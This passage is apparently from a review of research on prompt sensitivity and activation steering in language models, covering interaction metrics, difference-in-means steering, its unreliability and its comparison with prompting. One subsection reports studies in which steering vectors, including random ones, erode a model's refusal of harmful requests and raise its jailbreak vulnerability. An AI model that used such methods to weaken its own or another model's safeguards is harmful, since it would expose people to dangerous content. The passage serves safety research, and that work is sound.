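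But longer vectors cannot explain why the bound rises. If every activation at a layer were ten times longer, the distance between activations would be ten times larger and the gradient ten times smaller, so their product would stay the same. In some GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distance fell suddenly at certain layers while the gradient jumped, as would happen if the activations shrank.

### Convergence in the middle layers

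In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared how models represent English sentences and their paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They used a similarity measure that does not depend on scale. For each original, they found its nearest neighbour among the other originals and checked whether the paraphrases of those two sentences were also near each other. They then did the same starting from the paraphrases. In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, similarity was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and did not clearly drop until the last layer. Two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, showed the same pattern.

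This result is compatible with growing distances, because the measure would not change if every paraphrase moved away from its original by the same vector. A template could have this effect by shifting the activations of all questions similarly, without changing the relations between the questions.

Other studies measured the cosine between activations directly. *TokDrift* (2025) compared code before and after edits that didn't change its behaviour. The cosine was mostly high in the middle layers and fell at the output layer, but for two kinds of spacing edit it was low in the middle layers too. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), the cosine separated translations of the same sentence from unrelated pairs mainly in the middle layers. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) reports fairly high cosines in the final layers for reworded and translated reasoning problems, but it counted only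 pairs where the model answered both versions correctly, which favours convergence near the output.

High cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of convergence. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) notes that a transformer's activations lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs can have a high cosine. Comparing paraphrases with unrelated texts avoids this problem. *Identity as Attractor* (2026) found that paraphrases were much closer to one another than to control texts with a similar structure when activations were averaged over all tokens. Using only the last token gave a null result, which the paper attributes to that token encoding what is likely to come next rather than the meaning of the whole text.

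This matters for Liu and Chu's templates. Some end with "Answer:", where the natural next token is a letter, and others stop right after the last option, where a model might well start a new line. The last token's activation should differ between these two kinds of template even if the model represents the question's meaning equally well in both. The different endings may also be why the template explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did in nine of the 11 models.

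### Forcing the distance to zero

Liu and Chu's best evidence comes from activation patching. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation for one wording with the activation for another, which reduced the distance between them at that layer to zero. Before the replacement, the log probability of the right answer in Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge differed between the two wordings by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. The table shows how much of this difference remained afterward.

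| Where the activation was replaced | Remaining difference in log probability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | none |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 71% |

The reduction grew with depth in all 11 models. Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that the distance causes prompt sensitivity.

The test shows that the replaced activations carry part of the effect of the wording. But the same would be true of two prompts with quite different meanings, because the later layers compute only from activations. If Liu and Chu had replaced the activations of every token, the rest of the two runs would have been identical and the difference would have vanished. Some difference remained, so the later layers must still have used the original wording, presumably by attending to tokens that kept their own activations.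 Fewer layers can do this when the replacement comes later, so a later replacement should reduce the difference more, whatever the distances are.

The replacement also removes the difference in every direction, including any directions on which the answer depends. The experiment therefore suggests that the activations affect the answer, but it does not show that growing distance makes models sensitive to wording. To isolate the effect of distance, researchers could move the activation equally far in other directions and check whether the answer changes as much.

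### Splitting a score into interactions

Qin and colleagues consider distances too coarse, because they do not reveal which parts of the model's reasoning have changed. Their alternative is to split the output score into contributions from combinations of words. The score $v$ is the log odds of the right answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They keep the template fixed and mask words in the question and the options, replacing each with a special token that carries no meaning. The interaction $I_S$ is the part of the score that appears only when all the words in the set $S$ are visible:

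$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S').$$

Here $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible. For a single word, the interaction is the score with that word minus the score with none. For two words $a$ and $b$, it is $v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{none})$.

Take the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. The table gives invented scores for the answer "beginner" with two templates.

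| Visible words | Score with template 1 | Score with template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 |
| "green" | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| "hand" | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

With template 1, "green" contributes 0.4, "hand" contributes 0.6 and the pair contributes 2. With template 2, the same three contributions are 1.2, −0.2 and 2. Adding them to the starting score of −1 gives 2 for both templates, so the answer is equally probable even though the single words contribute differently.

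To measure such changes, Qin and colleagues scale the interactions so that the largest has size 1, and keep those larger than 0.1 with at least one of the two templates. Their metric, interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS), is the average relative change:

$$\mathrm{IPS} = \text{average over } S \text{ of } \frac{|I_S(T) - I_S(T')|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|I_S(T)| + |I_S(T')|\big)}.$$

They then average this over questions and pairs of templates $T$ and $T'$. In the example, dividing by the largest interaction gives 0.2, 0.3 and 1 for template 1, and 0.6, −0.1 and 1 for template 2. The relative changes are 1, 2 and 0, so the IPS is 1. A relative change cannot exceed 2, and reaches 2 whenever an interaction changes sign. The full method also subtracts the smallest interaction when scaling, and includes a second type of interaction that counts when any word in the set is visible.

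In one real case, a model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed its answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

### Four factors in 50 open models

Qin and colleagues applied the metric to 50 open models, using two multiple-choice benchmarks and five templates that differed only in capitals, colons and option markers. On ARC, the scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B. Models with higher scores gave less consistent answers. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions changed sign or changed more than twofold in size.

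Fine-tuning on instructions, larger size and a dense architecture were each associated with lower sensitivity. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The table shows typical comparisons and exceptions on ARC.

| Factor | Comparison that fits | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B: 1.655 before, 1.473 after | OLMoE-7B: 1.711 before, 1.723 after |
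| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct: 1.684 at 0.5B, 1.268 at 72B | Qwen3-Instruct: 1.484 at 4B, 1.499 at 8B |
| Dense architecture | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (dense): 1.484; Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (mixture): 1.580 | Mistral-7B (dense): 1.752; Mixtral-8x7B (mixture): 1.695 |

The exception for architecture may be due to size, since Mixtral uses 13 billion parameters for each token and Mistral-7B uses 7 billion. When Qin and colleagues compared four pairs of models matched by the number of parameters in use, the mixture-of-experts model was more sensitive in every pair. They suggest that changing the template may send the same question to different sub-networks.

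The fourth factor was worked examples in the prompt, which lowered the sensitivity of every model tested. In most models, the first example made the biggest difference. This agrees with the drop in PromptSensiScore that Zhuo and colleagues saw after adding one example, and with the stronger response of lexical task heads as examples accumulate. The result for model size is clearer than the mixed evidence from accuracy, but it is not uniform, since OLMo-2 models scored about 1.63 at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

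All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among at most a third of the words in the question and options. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were the most sensitive initially and hardly became more stable. Qin and colleagues conclude that models learn stable simple combinations more easily than stable complex ones. They found the same pattern with open-ended instructions, mainly in Llama 2 models, including when they paraphrased or reordered the instruction.

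The formula for interactions exactly reproduces the score of any model, even an untrained one, just as token patches exist in untrained transformers. The exact match therefore doesn't show that a model reasons by combining words in this way. Qin and colleagues give better evidence by showing that the largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions nearly reproduce the scores for all the masked versions of a question. But those versions are sentences with gaps, which users seldom send. If interactions change while the answer stays the same, the model could have a hidden fragility, or its scores could just be erratic on text with gaps.

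Part of the difference between simple and complex combinations may also come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction among $k$ words combines $2^k$ scores, which is 4 scores for two words and 256 for eight. If a new template adds independent random changes of equal size to all the scores, the typical change in the interaction grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ with every extra word. Interactions among many words could then be mostly noise and close to the metric's ceiling of 2. Anything that made a model's scores somewhat steadier would be visible first in interactions among few words, even if it had no special effect on simple combinations.

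## What is activation steering, and how reliable is it?

Activation steering changes a model's activations, as the patching experiments in earlier sections did, but its purpose is to control the model. It usually adds one fixed vector to the activations as the model writes its answer. The method needs no training, and on average it shifts many behaviours in the intended direction. But its effect varies greatly between inputs, and in tests on one chat model it pushed about a third of the answers the wrong way. Strong steering also makes text incoherent, and some vectors weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

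### The difference-in-means method

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023; also cited as Rimsky et al.) describes a popular version of the method, which has six steps.

1. Choose contrasting prompts. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question, followed by a different answer letter. One letter stands for the target behaviour and the other for its opposite.
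2. Run the model on all the prompts and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Average the activations for the target behaviour, and subtract the average for the opposite behaviour. The result is the steering vector.
4. Scale the vector by a multiplier. A negative multiplier should weaken the behaviour.
5. Give the model a new prompt and add the scaled vector at the chosen layer, for every token after the prompt.
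6. Measure how much of the behaviour the answers show, and test the model's general ability on unrelated questions.

If $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$, the steering vector and the steered activation are

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so most of what their activations contain cancels out.

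Suppose activations have two entries and there are two pairs. The activations for the target behaviour are $(3, 2)$ and $(5, 4)$, with an average of $(4, 3)$. Those for the opposite behaviour are $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 3)$, with an average of $(2, 3)$. The steering vector is the difference between these averages, $(2, 0)$. A multiplier of 1 moves a new activation from $(1, 4)$ to $(3, 4)$, and a multiplier of $-1$ moves it to $(-1, 4)$.

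An activation that starts at $(3, 4)$ moves to $(5, 4)$, although it already had more of the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation, because the multiplier alone does not determine how strongly the steered model shows the behaviour. Clamping avoids the problem by setting the component along the steering direction to a chosen value. With a value of 5, both activations end at $(5, 4)$.

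### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all. In the Llama 2 chat models, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter version and layers 14 and 15 of the 13-billion one. A vector recorded at layer 13 of the smaller model also worked at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by that layer the model may have already used the information the vector changes. But they used the same multiplier at every layer, so some layers might have done better with a different strength. Function vectors also had much less effect in late layers. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), steering vectors usually work best about halfway through the model.

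Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues steer every token after the prompt, which limits how strong the vector can be before the quality of the text drops. They suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might give a better trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

The example shows one way that steering too strongly can do damage. A multiplier of 10 moves $(1, 4)$ to $(21, 4)$. The next part of the model normalises the vector before using it. If this scales the vector's length to 1, the second entry becomes 0.19, compared with 0.97 without steering. Any information that the second entry carried about the user's question would then hardly reach later layers.

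Experiments show the same trade-off. Panickssery and colleagues limited the size of their multipliers because larger ones lowered the quality of the text, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that stronger steering made answers less relevant to the user's instruction with every method they tested. In earlier layers, the target's presence in the answers also rose at first and then fell as steering grew stronger.

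### From single pairs to persona vectors

Turner and colleagues introduced a simpler version, Activation Addition, in 2023. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, the method took the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts and added it at the first token position of a new prompt. It was tested only on GPT-2-XL and did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. In the same year, Zou and colleagues proposed several techniques for locating a model's representations of concepts such as honesty and emotion, including the difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues then used hundreds of pairs per behaviour to reduce noise.

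Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the steering vector with a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the target answer for six. The probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, but fell from 0.63 to 0.60 for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The paper's claim that the method works consistently for all seven is therefore too strong. The vector alone scored higher than a system prompt alone on four behaviours, and the two together scored highest on five. They acknowledge that better prompts might have done more.

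They also report that steering had no significant effect on general knowledge. On MMLU benchmark questions with two answer options, the unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. But guessing would score 0.50, so in the worst case steering removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

Researchers can also use a steering vector to detect a behaviour, because the dot product of an activation with the vector measures how far the activation extends in that direction. When Panickssery and colleagues took the dot product of a refusal vector with the activation at each token of an answer, the values were high for phrases such as "I cannot help".

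Other researchers have linked many behaviours to single directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) list truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among them in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Arditi and colleagues (2024) made the claim about refusal. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the approach to character traits, to monitor the traits as well as control them. Persona vectors are built by averaging activations over text that displays the trait, according to Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) in *Where Steering Signals Come From*.

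### Comparing steering with prompting

AxBench tests whether steering works better than prompting the model for the same result. Wu and colleagues used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of the four layers. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to general instructions. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request.

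A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but 0, 2 and 2 give 0, so a method cannot make up for ignoring the user's request by mentioning the concept more. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions, chose the steering strength on five of them and tested it on the other five.

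The table gives the average overall scores. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train small additions to the weights and activations, respectively. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without labels to rebuild activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. Each direction, called a feature, can serve as a steering vector.

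| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

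Prompting outscored every steering method in all four settings. Its lead was much larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, which used the prompts far better but gained little or nothing from steering.

The linear probe was the worst method in the table for steering, even though it was among the best for detecting concepts. When it compared a passage containing the concept with one that didn't, it ranked the first higher about 94 percent of the time. Difference in means detected concepts equally well but also steered poorly. A direction that reveals a concept may therefore work poorly for producing it, which is one reason to treat the two claims in the linear representation hypothesis separately.

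### What has changed since AxBench

Later work has improved the results for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features respond to a concept in the input or affect the output, but not both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the scores on the 9-billion-parameter model.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled features by matching them with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, several sets of features scored about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA models, though below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the concepts were different, and the new labels also raised the scores for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than in products.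 They also found that the judge had given some answers on the right topic no points for the concept.

Prompting no longer beats every steering method on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate the effect of prompts and reports higher scores than prompting in two of the four settings, one for each model. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the user's request. The prompting baseline seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* repeated it on the larger model and got 1.079. Simple difference-in-means vectors still score far below prompting. But AxBench tests whether a model of at most 9 billion parameters can work a given topic into its answers, so its results may not predict how well steering works on larger models or for traits such as honesty.

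### Inputs on which steering backfires

Steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They did this with the steering vector scaled by seven multipliers from $-1.5$ to 1.5, then fitted a line to the differences. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes.

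To see how one vector can have opposite effects, let $m(h)$ be the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding $v$ with a small multiplier $\lambda$ changes $m(h)$ by about $\lambda\, \nabla m(h) \cdot v$, by the same first-order approximation that Liu and Chu applied to rewordings.

In a real model, the gradient $\nabla m$ depends on the activation, so the same vector can shift answers differently on different prompts. With $v = (2, 0)$ and a multiplier of 1, the vector shifts the answer 0.6 towards the behaviour on a prompt whose gradient is $(0.3, 0.1)$, but 0.4 away from it on a prompt whose gradient is $(-0.2, 0.4)$. If the later layers were linear, the gradient would be the same for every prompt, and the vector would shift every answer equally.

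Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that each letter stood for the target behaviour equally often, but the models were still easier to steer when the target answer was a particular letter, or "Yes" instead of "No". The favoured answer depended on the dataset. In some datasets this bias explained much of the variation between inputs, so a vector that seems to control a behaviour may partly control the choice of a letter.

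Vectors also kept much of their effect when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt or user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average effect was weaker, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback because people often want steering to produce behaviour the model does not normally show.

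### Predicting failures

Braun and colleagues tested steering vectors on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. On average, the vector shifted about a third of the samples the wrong way, but this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. They found that two properties of the recorded activations predict how well a vector will work.

One of the two properties is agreement between the pairs. In the two-dimensional example, the pairs differed by $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$, each of which has a cosine of 0.89 with the steering vector. If they had differed by $(4, -6)$ and $(0, 6)$, the steering vector would still have been $(2, 0)$, but the cosines would have been 0.55 and 0. Datasets with low agreement were harder to steer and had more reversed effects. The other property is how cleanly the activations for the two behaviours separate along the steering direction. Researchers can check both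 properties before steering.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun's thesis, concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across multiple-choice datasets.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering failed into four types. In the most common type, which accounted for 30 to 90 percent of failures depending on the test, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper's interpretation is that the model did not encode the concept for those prompts. In another 10 to 27 percent of failures, the activations were highly sensitive to small disturbances. Steering had almost none of its intended effect at layers with high sensitivity.

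### The source of the recorded activations

Ye and colleagues changed only the text and token positions from which they took activations. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as mentioning cats, writing in a flattering style or refusing to answer. An output counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

Steering had an average success rate of 47.6 percent with activations from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, and 19.8 percent with activations averaged over answers that displayed it. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations work best when taken just before the model produces the behaviour. In a test on 16 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, activations recorded before the answer also worked far better than activations from text that already contained it.

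They then built prompts with an instruction, three examples and an unfinished answer. For the concept of dogs, one answer stopped at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at the last token also contains information unrelated to dogs, from the question and the unfinished answer. To remove it, they ran the final question and unfinished answer alone and subtracted the resulting activation. A context vector is defined by the same comparison, with and without a piece of context, but here it is applied to the residual stream. The table gives success rates in percent for vectors built by averaging.

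| Model | Nothing subtracted | Contrasting prompts subtracted | Same ending without the instruction and examples subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8 | 60.1 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 34.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 | 58.4 | 72.5 |

These figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so a user who chose the settings in advance would probably do worse. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings using separate questions, activations taken before the answer still worked better than those from finished answers.

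Braun and colleagues had compared seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, examples and an answer letter. The resulting vectors performed about equally well, though they often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. This may not conflict with the findings of Ye and colleagues, because Braun and colleagues always recorded activations at the answer letter or just before it, and never averaged over a long finished answer. They also measured shifts between two given answers, while Ye and colleagues required the model to write suitable text of its own.

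### Unintended harmful behaviour

A steering vector can change behaviours other than its target. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied whether a vector from one narrow task could make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, then computed the vector as the average difference between its activations and the original model's on the same programming requests. They added this vector to the original model and gave it harmful requests unrelated to programming.

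The original model almost never gave a harmful answer. With the vector, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. As the steering strength increased, harmful answers became more common, then less common because the text became incoherent.

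This vector came from a model trained on unsafe examples, so the result does not show that a vector for a trait such as politeness would be dangerous. The tests consisted of harmful requests, so they mainly show that the model stopped refusing.

Cao and colleagues cite other studies that are more relevant to ordinary steering. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusal, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the activations. Li and colleagues (2026) reported that vectors made by contrastive activation addition can make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found the same for vectors meant to reduce needless refusals or to enforce an output format. A test of general knowledge would not reveal these changes, so checking a steering vector for side effects also requires testing whether the model still refuses harmful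 requests.

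## Does steering do the same thing as a prompt?

Steering can imitate many prompts well, but matching a prompt exactly takes a different vector at almost every token. It is less clear whether a prompt can imitate steering. A proof from 2026 implies that no prompt gives a model exactly the same activations as a steering vector, but a prompt could still come close to them or produce the same behaviour. Getting past a model's safety training by steering therefore doesn't show that a user could do it with text.

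### A prompt as a form of steering

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measure what a prompt does to each token of an answer. They add an instruction to a prompt, for example to flatter the user, and let the model write an answer. They then run the model over that same answer twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and subtract the activations:

$$\delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}.$$

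If the two runs had different answers, the subtraction would also pick up the effect of the different words.

Adding $\delta_i$ to the unprompted activation of token $i$ gives its prompted activation, so at any one layer every prompt is equivalent to some set of added vectors. As with token patches, this is true by construction, and computing $\delta_i$ requires running the model with the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore looked for a simpler rule that predicts $\delta_i$.

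An ordinary steering vector would be exact only if every $\delta_i$ had the same direction and length. In practice the lengths vary greatly. When an instruction made Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic, it strongly changed the activations of some tokens and barely affected others. The strong changes tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have turned towards or away from flattery. The changes were similarly uneven for other models and traits.

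The effect also varied across layers. In some layers the instruction added almost nothing, except at the first few tokens of the question. Heyman and Vandeputte compared this pattern with the layers that Chen and colleagues had found best for steering with persona vectors. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the best layer was the last one where the instruction still made a large contribution, or the one right after it. Steering may work best there because the prompt would have made most of its contribution by that point.

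### Steering each token by a different amount

To imitate this unevenness, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength of steering depend on the token's own activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, z, \qquad g(h) = \max(0,\ u \cdot h + b).$$

The direction $z$ is the same for every token, and $g(h)$ sets how far the activation moves along it. Training finds $z$, $u$ and $b$ for each behaviour, and the user chooses the overall strength $\alpha$. Suppose $u = (1, -1)$, $b = -1$, $z = (0, 2)$ and $\alpha = 1$. For a token with activation $(4, 1)$, $u \cdot h + b$ is 2, so $g(h)$ is 2 and the activation moves to $(4, 5)$. For a token with activation $(1, 3)$, $u \cdot h + b$ is $-3$, so $g(h)$ is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

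They call this a prompt steering replacement model. One reason to expect it to work is that attention compares a query, computed from the token's own activation, with an instruction's keys, and the vector $u$ can act as such a key.

A replacement model can act at one layer or all of them. In the main version, training minimises the mean squared difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones. An alternative maximises the probability of the prompted answer, without matching activations.

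The table compares methods on AxBench, where prompting had beaten the original steering methods, and on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and trait scores from 0 to 100. For the traits, each steering method's strength is set so that its answers are as coherent as the prompted ones. All the steering methods except difference in means were trained to imitate the activations that a prompt produces.

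| Method | AxBench, Gemma 2 2B | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | Traits, Llama 3.2 3B | Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | Traits, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
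| Constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

The replacement model that acts at all layers beats prompting in all five columns. Constant vectors at all layers also beat prompting in three of them, which suggests that much of the gain comes from steering every layer and from the training objective. Varying the strength from token to token helps most when only one layer is steered, but even then it made no difference on the larger Gemma model.

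Steering methods can outperform the prompting they imitate because they learned from selected good answers, while the prompting baseline was scored on all its answers, including the failures. For the traits, Heyman and Vandeputte trained only on answers in which the prompt had worked and the text was coherent. For AxBench, a stronger model had written the training answers.

Prompting does better than steering on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions that a program can check. The table gives accuracy in percent. With neither steering nor an instruction, the models scored between 7 and 12 percent.

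| Model | Prompting | Best steering method for that model | Prompting plus one-layer replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

The middle column makes steering look better than it would if one method were used throughout, because it shows the best method for each model, and that method varies. The all-layer replacement model averages 67.7 percent over the four models, against 71.7 percent for prompting. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction cannot reproduce what those instructions do. The replacement models in this table therefore use the alternative version, which is trained on the text of the answers.

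Part of the gap arises because five of the 12 kinds of instruction contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, and a vector trained for "write several sections" can't specify three. Without those five, the all-layer replacement model beat prompting on three of the four models.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely steering reproduces a prompt's effect inside the model. Their relative error is the length of the difference between the two effects divided by the length of the prompt's effect, so a perfect imitation scores 0 and no steering scores 1. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer replacement model came closer to the prompt's effect from layer 10 onwards than paraphrases of the instruction did. Steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, worse than no steering, but below 1 in later layers. The later layers seem to move the effect to the tokens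 where a prompt would have acted, which may be why constant vectors work as well as they do.

### One altered token in place of an added one

Zhu and Zhu used the arithmetic of a single attention head to ask when prompting and steering have the same effect on the head's output. A prompt adds a token to the context, whereas steering alters a token that is already there.

Let $t$ be the last token of the input and $p$ a prompt token added after it, with unnormalised attention weights $w_t$ and $w_p$ and values $v_t$ and $v_p$. The head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. If steering changes $t$ so that it contributes as much to both sums as $t$ and $p$ would have done together, the output will be the same. The altered token needs the weight and value

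$$w_t' = w_t + w_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{w_t v_t + w_p v_p}{w_t + w_p}.$$

The first section described a head that gives a weight of 1 to each of two tokens, with values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An added token with a weight of 2 and the value $(-1, 1)$ changed the output to $(-0.25, 0.75)$. To get the same output by altering the second token, steering must raise its weight to 3 and change its value to $(-2/3, 1)$:

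$$\frac{1\,(1,0) + 3\,(-2/3,\ 1)}{4} = (-0.25,\ 0.75).$$

Steering adds one vector $r$ to the token's activation, and this vector has to produce both changes. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable $r$ exists if some direction $z$ changes the token's attention weight for the current query but has no effect on its value. The vector is then

$$r = \frac{w_p}{w_t + w_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z,$$

where $h_t$ and $h_p$ are the two tokens' activations. The first part gives the altered token the right value, and the number $c$ is chosen to give it the right weight. The condition is mild for a single head, because values have far fewer entries than activations, which leaves many directions that do not affect the value.

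Another token's query may give the added token a different weight, say 1 instead of 2. If the two original tokens still have weights of 1, the prompted output is now $(0, 2/3)$. The altered token still has the value $(-2/3, 1)$, and no weight on that value gives this output, so the vector, like a token patch, doesn't work for this token as it did for the one it was made for.

It can also fit some other tokens. The match still holds if the difference between the new query and the old one is orthogonal to both the change that $r$ makes to the key of $t$ and the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$. If keys have 128 entries, the query can change freely in at least 126 dimensions. If it also moves outside those dimensions, the error grows at most in proportion to how far outside it moves.

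Longer prompts are harder to match because every extra token has its own key and can add another direction in which the query must not change. Replacing $m$ prompt tokens by steering $k$ tokens with the same vector imposes up to $m + k$ such conditions. Matching a 50-token prompt by steering one token could leave as few as 77 of the 128 dimensions free. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Zhu and Zhu found that the number of free dimensions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered more tokens, and that the errors generally grew. Their tests included the normalisation and position encodings that the proof leaves out.

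The proof holds everything else in the model fixed, but steering at one layer changes the queries, keys and values in the next. In a real layer, one vector also has to work for many heads at once, which may be impossible. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model. They also compared their constructed vectors with ordinary difference-in-means vectors for safety. The main text describes the two as highly correlated, but it is safer to describe them as only partially aligned, which is what the appendix reports for a single model.

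### Steering only the start of an answer

A prompt comes at the start of the context but can affect everything after it. This led Zhu and Zhu to try prefix steering, which adds an existing steering vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens. The usual practice, which they call full steering, adds the vector throughout the answer.

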